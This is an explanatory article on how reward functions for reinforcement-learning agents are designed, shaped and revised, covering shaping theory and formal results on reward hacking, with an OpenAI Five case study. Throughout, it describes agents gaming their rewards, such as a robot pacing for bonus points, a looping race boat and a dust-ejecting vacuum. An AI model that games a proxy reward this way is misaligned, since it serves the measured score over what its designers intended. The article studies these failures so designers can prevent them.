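# Hand-written reward functions in long reinforcement-learning projects: how they are chosen, kept and revised

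## What a reward function is and why people write one by hand

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step it receives a description of the current situation (the state), chooses an action and gets a number, the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

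In some long projects, a team writes the reward function once, from its knowledge of the domain, and hardly changes it afterwards. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, trained in 2018 and 2019, is the best-documented case. Whether this approach is sensible depends on how much the numbers chosen at the start affect the agent's behaviour, and even a very small example shows that they can affect it a good deal.

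A robot stands in a corridor, three steps from a door. Its reward function pays 10 for reaching the door, which ends the episode (one complete attempt), and 0 for every other step. Designers usually count later rewards for less: they multiply each reward by a discount factor, written γ and set just below 1, once for every step of delay. The discounted sum over an episode is the return. With γ = 0.9, low for a real project but convenient for arithmetic, a policy that walks straight to the door earns 0, 0 and 10, and its return is

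0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

A policy that wastes two steps before setting off gets a return of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, and a policy that never reaches the door gets 0. Training that raises the expected return therefore favours the direct walk.

### The designers' measure and the agent's reward

The people who build the robot judge it by their own measure, the task metric, which might be the share of attempts that end at the door. The task metric may differ from the reward function, and much of the difficulty of writing rewards comes from this difference.

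Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the gap a formal treatment, with terms borrowed from evolution. A fitness function F scores the whole history of an agent's life in an environment. A reward function, which is a separate object, drives the agent's learning during that life. Given a particular agent and a range of environments, the optimal reward function is the one that leads, through learning, to the highest expected fitness. Later work calls the search for it the reward design problem. In the version that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, use, the designer must choose the reward R whose trained policy scores best on the designers' measure F. If A(R) stands for the policy that a learning algorithm A produces from the reward R, the goal is

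R* = argmax F(A(R)), taken over all the rewards R that the designer is willing to consider.

Because the formula includes the learning algorithm, the best reward depends on how the agent learns and for how long, as well as on what the designers want. The same reward can work well in one training set-up and poorly in another, even when the goal is the same. Reward design is slow because, in general, the only sure way to find F(A(R)) is to train a policy on R and evaluate it.

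The reward function R that produces the most fitness is not always the fitness function F itself. Singh and colleagues showed this in a simulated six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for every time step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under them for 75,000 steps. The best one gave 1.0 to an agent that was fed but thirsty, 0.5 to one that was fed and not thirsty, −0.01 to one that was hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 to one that was both hungry and thirsty. It therefore penalized a hungry agent by a further 0.04 for thirst, which is not part of the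 fitness function.

Every reward that beat the best reward based on hunger alone contained such a penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents drank a great deal and ate too seldom. This is a toy world with one simple learning algorithm, and the exact figures don't apply outside it. But the search covered every candidate on the list, so the result doesn't depend on a designer's skill or luck. Anyone who knew the rules of this world would guess that water matters, but it is much less clear that they would arrive at 0.04.

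*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) attributes results of this kind to the agent's limitations. When an agent cannot fully achieve the designer's goal, the designer can gain by giving it a different one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers are limited too, and may mistakenly write a reward that differs from the one they meant. A reward function can therefore depart from the task metric on purpose, to help a weak learner, or by accident, because somebody forgot something, and the code does not show which.

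### Paying only for success

The simplest reward function rewards only the final outcome. This is called a sparse reward, and an untrained agent may never receive it. Suppose the robot must make twenty correct moves in a row to reach a door at the end of a maze, choosing from four directions each time. A robot that moves at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until it does, every attempt has a return of zero, so a learning algorithm that works by comparing returns has no differences to learn from.

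Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate results, which turns the sparse reward into a shaped one. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts normally replace the true metric, which is sparse and hard to learn from, with a more frequent reward that they find by trial and error. In principle, designers can do this without changing the goal. Many reward functions induce the same best behaviour, and some of them lead to faster learning than others (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022). One family of extra rewards, known as potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but rewards that designers add by feel carry no such guarantee.

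In the corridor, a reward added to help the robot can change which policy is best. Suppose the designers paint a mark on the floor one step from the start, on the way to the door, and give the robot a reward of 1 whenever it steps onto the mark. Walking directly to the door now earns 1, 0 and 10, for a return of 9.1. Pacing on and off the mark forever earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of about 5.3. Walking to the door is still the better policy, and the robot now gets some encouragement on its first step. If the designers raise the reward for the mark to 2, the walk returns 10.1 and the pacing about 10.5, so the best policy never reaches the door.

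Reward hacking means earning high reward in ways that do not serve the task the designers intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more, and a boat in a racing game that circles for points instead of finishing the race.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write in the field's standard textbook that the reward should tell the agent what its designers want achieved, not how to achieve it. Under this rule, a chess program should earn reward for winning but not for taking pieces, since it might otherwise learn to take pieces and lose. Booth and colleagues quote the rule at the start of their paper, but reply that designers seldom follow it in practice and that the textbook itself breaks it, in an agent whose reward includes a bonus for exploration.

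The rule would have prevented the robot from pacing, but a robot trained under it will not learn to get through a maze of twenty turns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly matched to what the designer wants, and rewards that match it well but are hard to learn from. Designers can soften this trade-off by putting their knowledge elsewhere, such as in the policy from which training starts, but they cannot always avoid it.

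A team that decides to reward intermediate results has to choose which results to reward and how much reward to give for each. Algorithms can infer a reward function from demonstrations of the task, or from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better, but a new domain may have no suitable data. Writing the function by hand requires only someone who knows the domain and can program. The resulting function takes almost no compute to run at each of many millions of steps, and anyone on the team can read it.

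Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most research reports results on established benchmarks, which come with a reward function already written. As a result, the large literature on learning algorithms contains little experience of writing reward functions relative to its size. In a real application, though, the choice of reward becomes a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

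### What "fixed" can mean

Reports often state that a project used a fixed reward, and the word can cover quite different practices.

In the narrowest sense, a fixed reward is one that does not change during a single training run. It can still be rewritten any number of times between runs. A team that trains forty agents on forty versions of the reward and publishes the last has used a fixed reward in this sense, even though that reward came from a long search.

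A team may instead keep the list of rewarded events and change the weights, which set the size of each reward. The robot still gets a reward for the mark and another for the door, but the reward for the mark drops from 2 to 1. In the corridor, this change decides whether the robot ever reaches the door, though it can look minor. Sometimes the list matters more than the weights, because an event that isn't on it can never be rewarded. There is some reason to think that lists tend to stay the same once written. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, receives feedback on the trained policy and revises the reward. Further rounds of revision brought less and less improvement. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that most of these rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. It is unclear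 whether human teams behave the same way.

In the strictest sense, a fixed reward stays the same across a whole project, through every run and every change to the agent or the environment. Few long projects would fully meet this standard. A more useful, looser definition is a reward whose terms and weights the team chooses before the main training and afterwards changes only slightly or not at all. A slight change must be small in its effect on behaviour as well as in the size of the edit, as the corridor example shows.

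The same reward function can favour different behaviour if the discount factor changes. Suppose the team leaves the reward for the mark at 1 and raises the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the robot gives more weight to the distant future. The walk to the door now returns 10.8 and endless pacing about 50, so the best policy changes from walking to the door to pacing.

It also matters whether a change was planned. The designers might decide before training that the reward for the mark will shrink steadily from 1 to 0 over the first half of the run. This schedule is part of the original design, so another team could repeat it exactly, and the designers can truthfully say they set their reward once. A correction is unplanned if someone watches the robot pace, works out why and cuts the reward for the mark. It depends on what the trained agent did, so nobody could have written it down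 beforehand. An agent that has paced for a month and then trains on the corrected reward starts with a habit of pacing, and it may end up with a different policy from an agent that had the corrected reward all along.

### Reasons to leave a reward alone, and the risk

The simplest reason to write a reward function by hand is that testing many candidates takes too much computing. A team can judge a new reward only by training on it, so if a run takes a month, ten candidates take ten months of computing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that some automated systems screen candidate rewards before any training, because training a policy for each would take too much computing. This alone may lead a team on a long project to write the reward by hand, since the team can do only one or two full runs and needs a reward that is good enough at the outset.

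A stable reward also keeps results comparable. The same walk to the same door has a return of 8.1 with no payment for the mark, 9.1 with a payment of 1 and 10.1 with a payment of 2. If a team edits the reward halfway through, its graph of returns will jump even if the agent's skill hasn't changed. A separate task metric, such as the share of attempts that reach the door, avoids this problem if the team has one and records it throughout. Booth and colleagues point out that a comparison can be unfair even when the reward is held constant. If designers tuned the reward until it worked well with one algorithm, and performance drops when they remove a component of that algorithm, the component may have been valuable, or the reward may simply have suited the original algorithm.

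Changing the reward function can also disrupt learning. Many algorithms estimate the agent's expected return from each state and use these estimates to decide which actions to encourage. Because the estimates are based on past rewards, they become wrong when the reward changes, and until the algorithm corrects them it may push the policy in the wrong direction. Small changes should do less harm than large ones, so this is as much a reason to revise the reward gradually as to leave it unchanged.

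The main risk of writing a reward by hand is making an error that nobody looks for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to cross open ground. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Later the robot meets lava, which her reward doesn't account for, and drives in. There was no lava during training, so a reward that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignored it. Alice therefore could not have discovered the omission from good training results, however many she had.

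A long project is more exposed to mistakes in the reward function than a short one. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that its earlier versions never met, and parts of the reward function that had no effect early on may later govern its behaviour. By then the team has had months of good results and has little reason to re-examine the function. If the team also uses the return to measure success, as Booth and colleagues say researchers often do, an agent that exploits a mistake in the reward will appear to be improving.

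## Theory: when added rewards and small changes alter the best behaviour

In the corridor, adding a reward of 1 for the painted mark did not change the best policy, but a reward of 2 made endless pacing optimal. The designers can check this by hand in a corridor with three steps and one mark, but not in a game with millions of possible situations, so it would help to know beforehand which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gave the answer that the field still uses.

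Their method starts from a potential, a score Φ(s) that the designers attach to each state s according to how promising they think it is. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Roughly speaking, the agent gains reward for moving to a higher-scoring state and loses it if it returns. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this extra reward, F, to any reward function does not change which policies are optimal, whatever scores the designers choose.

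### Why the payments cancel

Consider an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first extra reward is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next one arrives a step later, so the return counts it as γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the one after that as γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂). Each intermediate potential appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and always with the same power of γ. After T steps all that remains of the sum is

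γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the first term is zero. If it never ends, the term shrinks towards zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, add that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which is useful because trained agents seldom reach the exact optimum.

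Giving the mark a potential of 2.22 and every other position a potential of 0 fixes the problem in the corridor. With γ = 0.9, stepping onto the mark still earns a reward of 0.9 × 2.22, or 2, but stepping off it now gives a reward of −2.22. That penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 2.22 and exactly cancels the gain. Pacing forever now returns 0, and walking to the door returns 8.1 again.

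### A bonus for progress

The best-known example of a bonus going wrong involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

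Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal beyond the last one. Each step scores −1, except the final step into the goal, which scores 100, and there is no discounting. A direct ride scores −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward step between positions raises this to 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step forward followed by a step back now scores 2 − 1 = 1, so every such detour adds to the total. A bicycle that makes a thousand detours before finishing scores 1,106, and one that keeps making them increases its score without limit.

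The potential-based version gives the four positions scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a score of 9 as well. A forward step still earns the bonus of 3, but a backward step now loses an extra 3. A detour therefore scores 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus. The direct ride scores 106 and a ride with one detour 104, compared with 97 and 95 originally. Every ride that reaches the goal gains 9, however many detours it takes.

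Turning the bonus into a penalty also removes the loop, but it makes the reward depend on the designer's judgement of which moves lead to the goal. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a grid world where each move that does not lead towards the goal gets a reward of −1 and each move that does gets 0. The agent can no longer gain reward by circling, but if the designer's judgement is wrong, or if somebody moves the goal, it learns the wrong route. A potential can contain the same mistake without changing which route is best.

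Designers still have a reason to choose Φ well. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) equals the best return obtainable from s, the shaped problem has an optimal value of zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. Nobody knows that function in advance, but people who know the domain can estimate it. For a grid in which a move succeeds about 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a version in which the agent had to collect flags in order, they based the estimate on the number of flags still to collect. Such estimates are a disciplined way to use knowledge that designers otherwise put into bonuses by intuition.

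### What the guarantee requires

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if an added reward is not potential-based, it changes the best policy in some environments. It need not do so in all of them. The reward of 1 for the mark is not potential-based, yet it does not change the best policy in this particular corridor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The original guarantee is more useful to a team that expects its environment to change, because that guarantee holds whatever the environment's rules are. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even with certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment responds to actions.

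Multiplying the whole reward function by a positive number is also safe. Knox points out that adding a constant to every step is safe only if all possible episodes from a given state have the same length. If the designers add 2 to every reward in the original corridor, the walk to the door returns 2 + 1.8 + 9.72, or about 13.5, before the episode ends. A robot that wanders forever gets more, 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.

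The cancellation depends on conditions that a long project can easily break. The γ in the shaping formula must match the γ in the return, so a team that raises the discount factor during training must recompute the extra rewards. Potentials must be zero wherever an episode can end or, if there is no discounting and every policy eventually finishes, equal across all endings. Otherwise an agent can increase its return by stopping in a state with a high potential. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials may change over time if the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one it was credited with on arrival.

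*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists stored experience and reward normalisation among the features of modern training systems that affect whether the guarantee holds. A system that stores old steps together with their rewards may train on a bonus computed from one potential and the matching deduction computed from another, so the two may not cancel. A system that rescales rewards during training may cause the same problem by dividing the bonus and the deduction by different numbers.

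With several agents, there may be no single best policy to preserve, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. The single-agent reasoning carries over because, when the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which its extra rewards cancel.

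The theorem shows that shaping preserves the equilibria, but not which one the agents will learn. Two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right, and either habit is an equilibrium. Shaping affects what the robots try early in training, and that may determine which habit they form.

### The effect of a small change in the weights

Changing a reward weight is usually not a potential-based change, so its effects do not cancel. There is still a limit on how much they can cost. Suppose that an old reward function R and a new one R′ differ by at most ε on any step. For any one policy, the two returns can then differ by at most

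ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ).

Let π be the best policy under R, and π′ the best under R′. The switch to R′ can lower the return of π by at most ε/(1 − γ), and it can raise the return of π′ by at most the same amount. Before the switch, π was at least as good as π′. Afterwards, π′ can therefore be ahead by no more than

2ε / (1 − γ).

This is the most a team can lose, measured by the new reward, by keeping the old policy. In a long game the designers might set γ to 0.9993, which makes 1/(1 − γ) about 1,429. A change of 0.01 per step then allows a loss of up to 28.6, nearly three times the reward for reaching the door in the corridor.

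That figure is a worst case, reached only in a rather contrived situation. Suppose an agent must choose one of two rooms and stay there. Both give a reward of about 1 per step, with the left room giving very slightly more. The designers then lower the left room's reward to 0.99 and raise the right room's to 1.01. An agent that stays in the left room now gets 0.02 less per step than it would in the right room, forever, which adds up to a loss of 28.6. Even this is only about 2% of the total return, because the agent still collects roughly 1 on every step.

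Most edits have a smaller effect, because most weights apply to occasional events. If the edited event can occur at most k times in an episode, the same argument limits the loss to 2εk. For example, changing the reward for an event that can happen only once by 0.01 can cause a loss of at most 0.02. Whether an edit is small therefore depends on how often the agent can trigger the reward, as well as how much the number has changed.

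The bound limits the loss in return, but designers usually care about a task metric, such as the share of attempts that end at the door. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, walking to the door and pacing endlessly both return 10 when the reward at the mark is exactly 1.9. At 1.89, walking returns more (9.99 against 9.95), and at 1.91, pacing does (10.05 against 10.01). If the reward rises from 1.89 to 1.91, a robot that keeps walking to the door loses only about 0.04 in return, well within the bound of 0.4. However, the share of attempts that end at the door under the best policy falls from 100% to zero. A small edit near such a tie can therefore have a very large effect on the task metric, and in a complex environment nobody knows where the ties are.

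### When a higher reward can mean a worse result

Using the bound also requires knowing ε. A team knows the size of its own edits, but not how far its reward function departs from what it wants. Theoretical work on reward hacking studies this gap by comparing a true reward, whose return measures what the designers want, with a proxy, the reward on which the agent trains.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the return under the proxy can never lower the true return. In the paper's example, a robot chooses which rooms of a house to clean. The true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable here, because any two rooms have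 a higher total true reward than any single room. If the true reward for the kitchen is 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although their true rewards total only 2.5.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues nearly rules out making a pair of reward functions unhackable by choosing weights carefully. It covers reward functions that depend only on the current state and action, in environments with finitely many states and actions where the agent can reach every state. It also requires the set of policies under consideration to contain an open set, meaning that the action probabilities of at least some policies can be adjusted slightly in any way without leaving the set. Under these conditions, a pair is unhackable only if both reward functions rank all policies in the set identically or at least one of them gives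 every policy the same return.

The reason is geometric. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state. If we treat these visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point and each reward function defines the direction in which return increases fastest. When two reward functions define different directions, some small step increases return under one and decreases it under the other. An open set of policies contains both ends of such a step, so the two reward functions rank those two policies in opposite order.

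The cleaning robot example also stops being reassuring once behaviour can be random. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. One robot cleans only the kitchen, every day. Another cleans both the attic and the bedroom, but only on 60% of days. The second robot gets a higher average proxy reward than the first (1.2 a day against 1), but its work has a lower average true value (1.5 a day against 2).

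In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It fails for finite sets of policies, where useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this exception, which holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. In a blog post about the original paper, Skalse concedes that the exception is unlikely to help in practice, because the proxies are almost identical to the true reward on the chosen policies.

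Some later papers state that a reward must be a multiple of the true reward to be unhackable. This is slightly too strict, since the theorem requires only the same ranking, which potential-based shaping also preserves. A designer can therefore add potential-based rewards to a correct reward function without making it hackable. Bonuses chosen by feel will almost never preserve the ranking.

The theorem establishes only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and training may never come near that pair. Skalse and colleagues say themselves that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any reversal, however small. It also counts a policy that scores very well on the true reward but badly on the proxy, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which an agent trained on the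 proxy is unlikely to find. Still, the theorem means that showing a hand-written reward to be a reasonable simplification of the goal is not enough to prove it safe.

### Weaker conditions and partial guarantees

Later work has tried to replace this all-or-nothing test with one a designer could use. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the way designers choose a proxy, which is to imagine typical behaviour and pick a reward that tracks their goal under it. In traffic made up mostly of human drivers, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. They call the proxy hackable if optimising it produces a lower true return than the base policy had. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations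 the base policy never reaches, and they find such differences common in realistic cases, so a small, uniform ε describes a forgotten term poorly.

Their remedy is to penalise the agent for straying from the base policy. The penalty uses the χ² divergence, which compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. It is 0 if the frequencies match and infinite if the new policy goes somewhere the base policy never goes. The guarantee rests on splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part that is unrelated to it. If r is the correlation, D the divergence and G the rise in average proxy reward, in standard deviations under the base policy, then the true reward rises by at least

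(G − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

of its own standard deviations. With r = 0.8, G = 1.5 and D = 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If the agent reaches the same G by straying further, so that D = 9, the formula gives −0.375, and the true reward may have fallen.

This guarantee suits projects that start with a decent policy and want to improve it moderately, such as fine-tuning a language model. It is much less useful for training an agent from random behaviour to expert play, because the agent is supposed to move far from its starting policy, and the guarantee stops holding as it does so.

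Two newer papers build on the same definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a proxy until its optimal policy is provably no worse than a reference policy under the true reward. This guarantee is modest, since a policy can match its reference and still fall well short of what the designers hoped for. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the whole set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, so the policy does not depend on any one proxy being right.

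*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a more general proof of the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues. The proof also covers a reward that stays fixed while the rules of the environment change, which matters to any project that trains in an imperfect simulator or in a game whose publisher updates it. The paper then sets small reversals aside and calculates how large one can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward function stays the same, and the change alters the probabilities of what happens next by at most one in a thousand. With γ = 0.99, two policies can still swap places by a margin of up to about 9, out of a maximum return of 100. With γ = 0.9993, the margin can reach about 840 out of 1,429. The margin grows because small risks add up over more steps. A one-in-a-thousand risk per step of falling into a pit is minor over a hundred steps but close to decisive over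 several thousand.

### Agents that never reach the optimum

Nearly all of these results compare only the returns of finished policies and leave out how an agent would find them. By that standard, the thirst penalty used by Singh and colleagues had no purpose, even though it helped their limited agents.

The same omission can make a provably harmless reward harmful in practice. If the last position before the door has a potential of −100, a robot loses 90 by stepping there and gains 100 one step later by going through the door. The discounted sum is zero, so walking to the door is still the best policy. But a robot that has never reached the door has only seen the loss of 90. It may learn to avoid that position, and training may end before it discovers the later gain.

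Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values already include the potential. For these algorithms, shaping is therefore an initial guess at the Q-values. Enough experience will correct a bad guess, but a real project can collect only a limited amount.

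Incomplete training can also hide a bad reward. When the mark gives a reward of 2, the best policy is to pace forever, but pacing once before walking to the door raises the return only from 10.1 to about 10.2. A learner with noisy estimates could take a long time to detect so small a gain. Meanwhile, the designers would see the robot reliably reach the door and conclude that their reward was sound. Skalse and colleagues warn that better optimisation often brings sudden, qualitative changes in behaviour, so a longer run or an improved algorithm could expose the fault even if the reward stayed the same.

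One possible defence is to stop optimising at the right moment. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation of the proxy grows stronger. If the true reward has risen and then begun to fall, it will not recover, and the designers should go back to the peak. The proof concerns a family of output distributions controlled by a single setting, such as how strongly a system selects among a language model's answers. It does not obviously apply to months of training on a changing stream of experience. Even where it does apply, finding the peak requires some measure of the true reward.

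The result of training also depends on where the agent starts, because it can carry behaviour learned under an earlier reward into training on a later one, as with the robot that had been pacing for a month.

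## OpenAI Five: how the reward was written and what was changed

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character who fights, collects gold and experience, and grows stronger. Groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, walk along three paths, called lanes, towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Towers and other buildings stand in their way. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the central building of the enemy base, usually after about 45 minutes.

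OpenAI Five plays Dota 2 with five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. Each copy chooses an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game. The network learned by playing against itself, mostly against its latest version and in 20% of games against older ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) dates the training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. On 13 April 2019, the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil. It played a limited version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules rather than the network chose which items to buy.

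The team wanted to beat professional players, so their task metric was simple. But a reward for winning alone would have been very sparse, arriving about once in 20,000 actions, so they wrote a shaped reward.

### One initial design and an unknown number of edits

Berner and colleagues say they built the reward function once, at the start of the project, based on the team's familiarity with the game. They made "minor tweaks when game versions changed" and found that their initial choice of what to reward worked fairly well.

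Other parts of the paper suggest that the reward was less settled. Berner and colleagues give three reasons why their code and environment kept changing. One is that they altered the training process as they experimented and learned, which is separate from adapting to new versions of the game. Their first example of this is "reward structure". They also list the major changes made during the run and note in the caption that they left out minor changes to the environment, including "improvements to partial reward weights".

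All of this can be true at once if the edits were small and only some of them followed an update from Valve, the game's publisher. The list records three major updates during the run, in August 2018, December 2018 and April 2019. If the team had edited the reward only after updates, it would have made few edits. In 2018 the team had already said that its own Dota experts set the weights, which had been tweaked a handful of times since. The paper has no log of the weights by date, so nobody outside the team can count the later edits or say what each one did.

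The date of "the start of the project" also matters. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* has a timeline that begins on 1 March 2017 with a single hero in a very simple version of the game. The 2017 agent, which played one against one, had its own shaped reward. It was rewarded for kills, last hits (landing the killing blow on a creep) and creep blocking (standing in the way of one's own creeps to slow them down). Neither of the published reward tables for the five-player game includes creep blocking, so the list of rewarded events changed between the two games.

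OpenAI (2018) reported in a post that the system, as it stood on 6 June 2018, had already beaten several amateur teams. The start date of the long run is slightly uncertain, because in August OpenAI (2018) wrote that the current network contained parameters in training since 9 June, three weeks before the date in the paper. Either way, the team began the ten-month run with a reward very similar to one that had just produced a competent agent.

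### The weights

Two versions of the reward weights are public. The earlier one, which the team put online in 2018, has no rewards for couriers or the Aegis. These became relevant only in July and August of that year, so their absence is consistent with a date of about June. The later version is in the paper by Berner and colleagues. Their text is dated 2021, but OpenAI's *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (2019) gives its publication date as 13 December 2019.

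| Event | 2018 | 2019 | Who receives it (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5, half of it for the fall of the ancient | 5 | whole team |
| Ancient's health, from full to zero | 5 | 5 | whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 6 | whole team |
| Destroying a tower (tiers 1, 2, 3, 4) | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | whole team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | 2.25 | whole team |
| Destroying the last enemy barracks, extra | 4 | 4 | whole team |
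| Gaining the Aegis | none | 5 | whole team |
| Death of the courier | none | −2 | whole team |
| Own health, from zero to full | 2 | 2 | one hero |
| Own mana (energy for spells), from zero to full | 0.75 | 0.75 | one hero |
| Experience, per unit | 0.002 | 0.002 | one hero |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | 0.006 | one hero |
| Gold spent without using the courier, per unit | none | 0.0006 | one hero |
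| Dying | −1 | −1 | one hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.6 | one hero |
| Last hit | 0.16 | −0.16 | one hero |
| Deny (killing one's own creep before an enemy can) | 0.2 | 0.15 | one hero |
| Leaving the assigned lanes | −0.02, no unit given | −0.15 per second | one hero |

OpenAI's June post describes the reward as mostly the measures human players use to judge how they are doing, such as wealth, kills, deaths and last hits. The table matches this description. A keen player could have written most of it quickly, though perhaps not with these numbers.

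A hero who collects 1,000 gold in the opening minutes gets a reward of nearly 6, which is more than the reward for winning. Two of the negative numbers correct for other rows. For example, a hero who kills an enemy gains gold and experience, which are already rewarded, so the −0.6 for a kill offsets part of that reward. The total for a kill is still positive.

Only the ratios between the rewards matter much, because the training system divides all rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. Doubling every reward in the table would have had little lasting effect.

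### Health

Most rows pay a flat rate per unit or per event, but health does not. If x is the fraction of full health that a hero has left, its health is worth

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2,

and the weight of 2 in the table multiplies this, which leaves x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴. A hero at full health scores 2. At half health the score is 0.5 + 1 − 0.0625, or about 1.44, and a dead hero scores 0. Losing the first half of its health therefore costs a hero 0.56, and losing the second half costs 1.44. The contrast is sharper at the extremes, since the first tenth of health costs 0.10 and the last tenth 0.44.

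Players know that damage matters more to a hero who is close to death, and the curve encodes this. Berner and colleagues say they set the curve once and left it unchanged for the whole project, a stronger claim than they make for any other part of the reward. The weight of 2 is also the same in both versions of the table.

### Where the reward resembles potential-based shaping

Berner and colleagues say that they modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping and that the guarantees of that method do not apply. The resemblance is closer in some rows of the reward table than in others.

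For health, the formula scores the hero's current state, and the reward at each step is the change in that score. A hero loses reward when it takes damage and regains the same amount when it heals, so repeated injury and recovery cannot add up to a net gain. The rewards for mana and damage to buildings work the same way.

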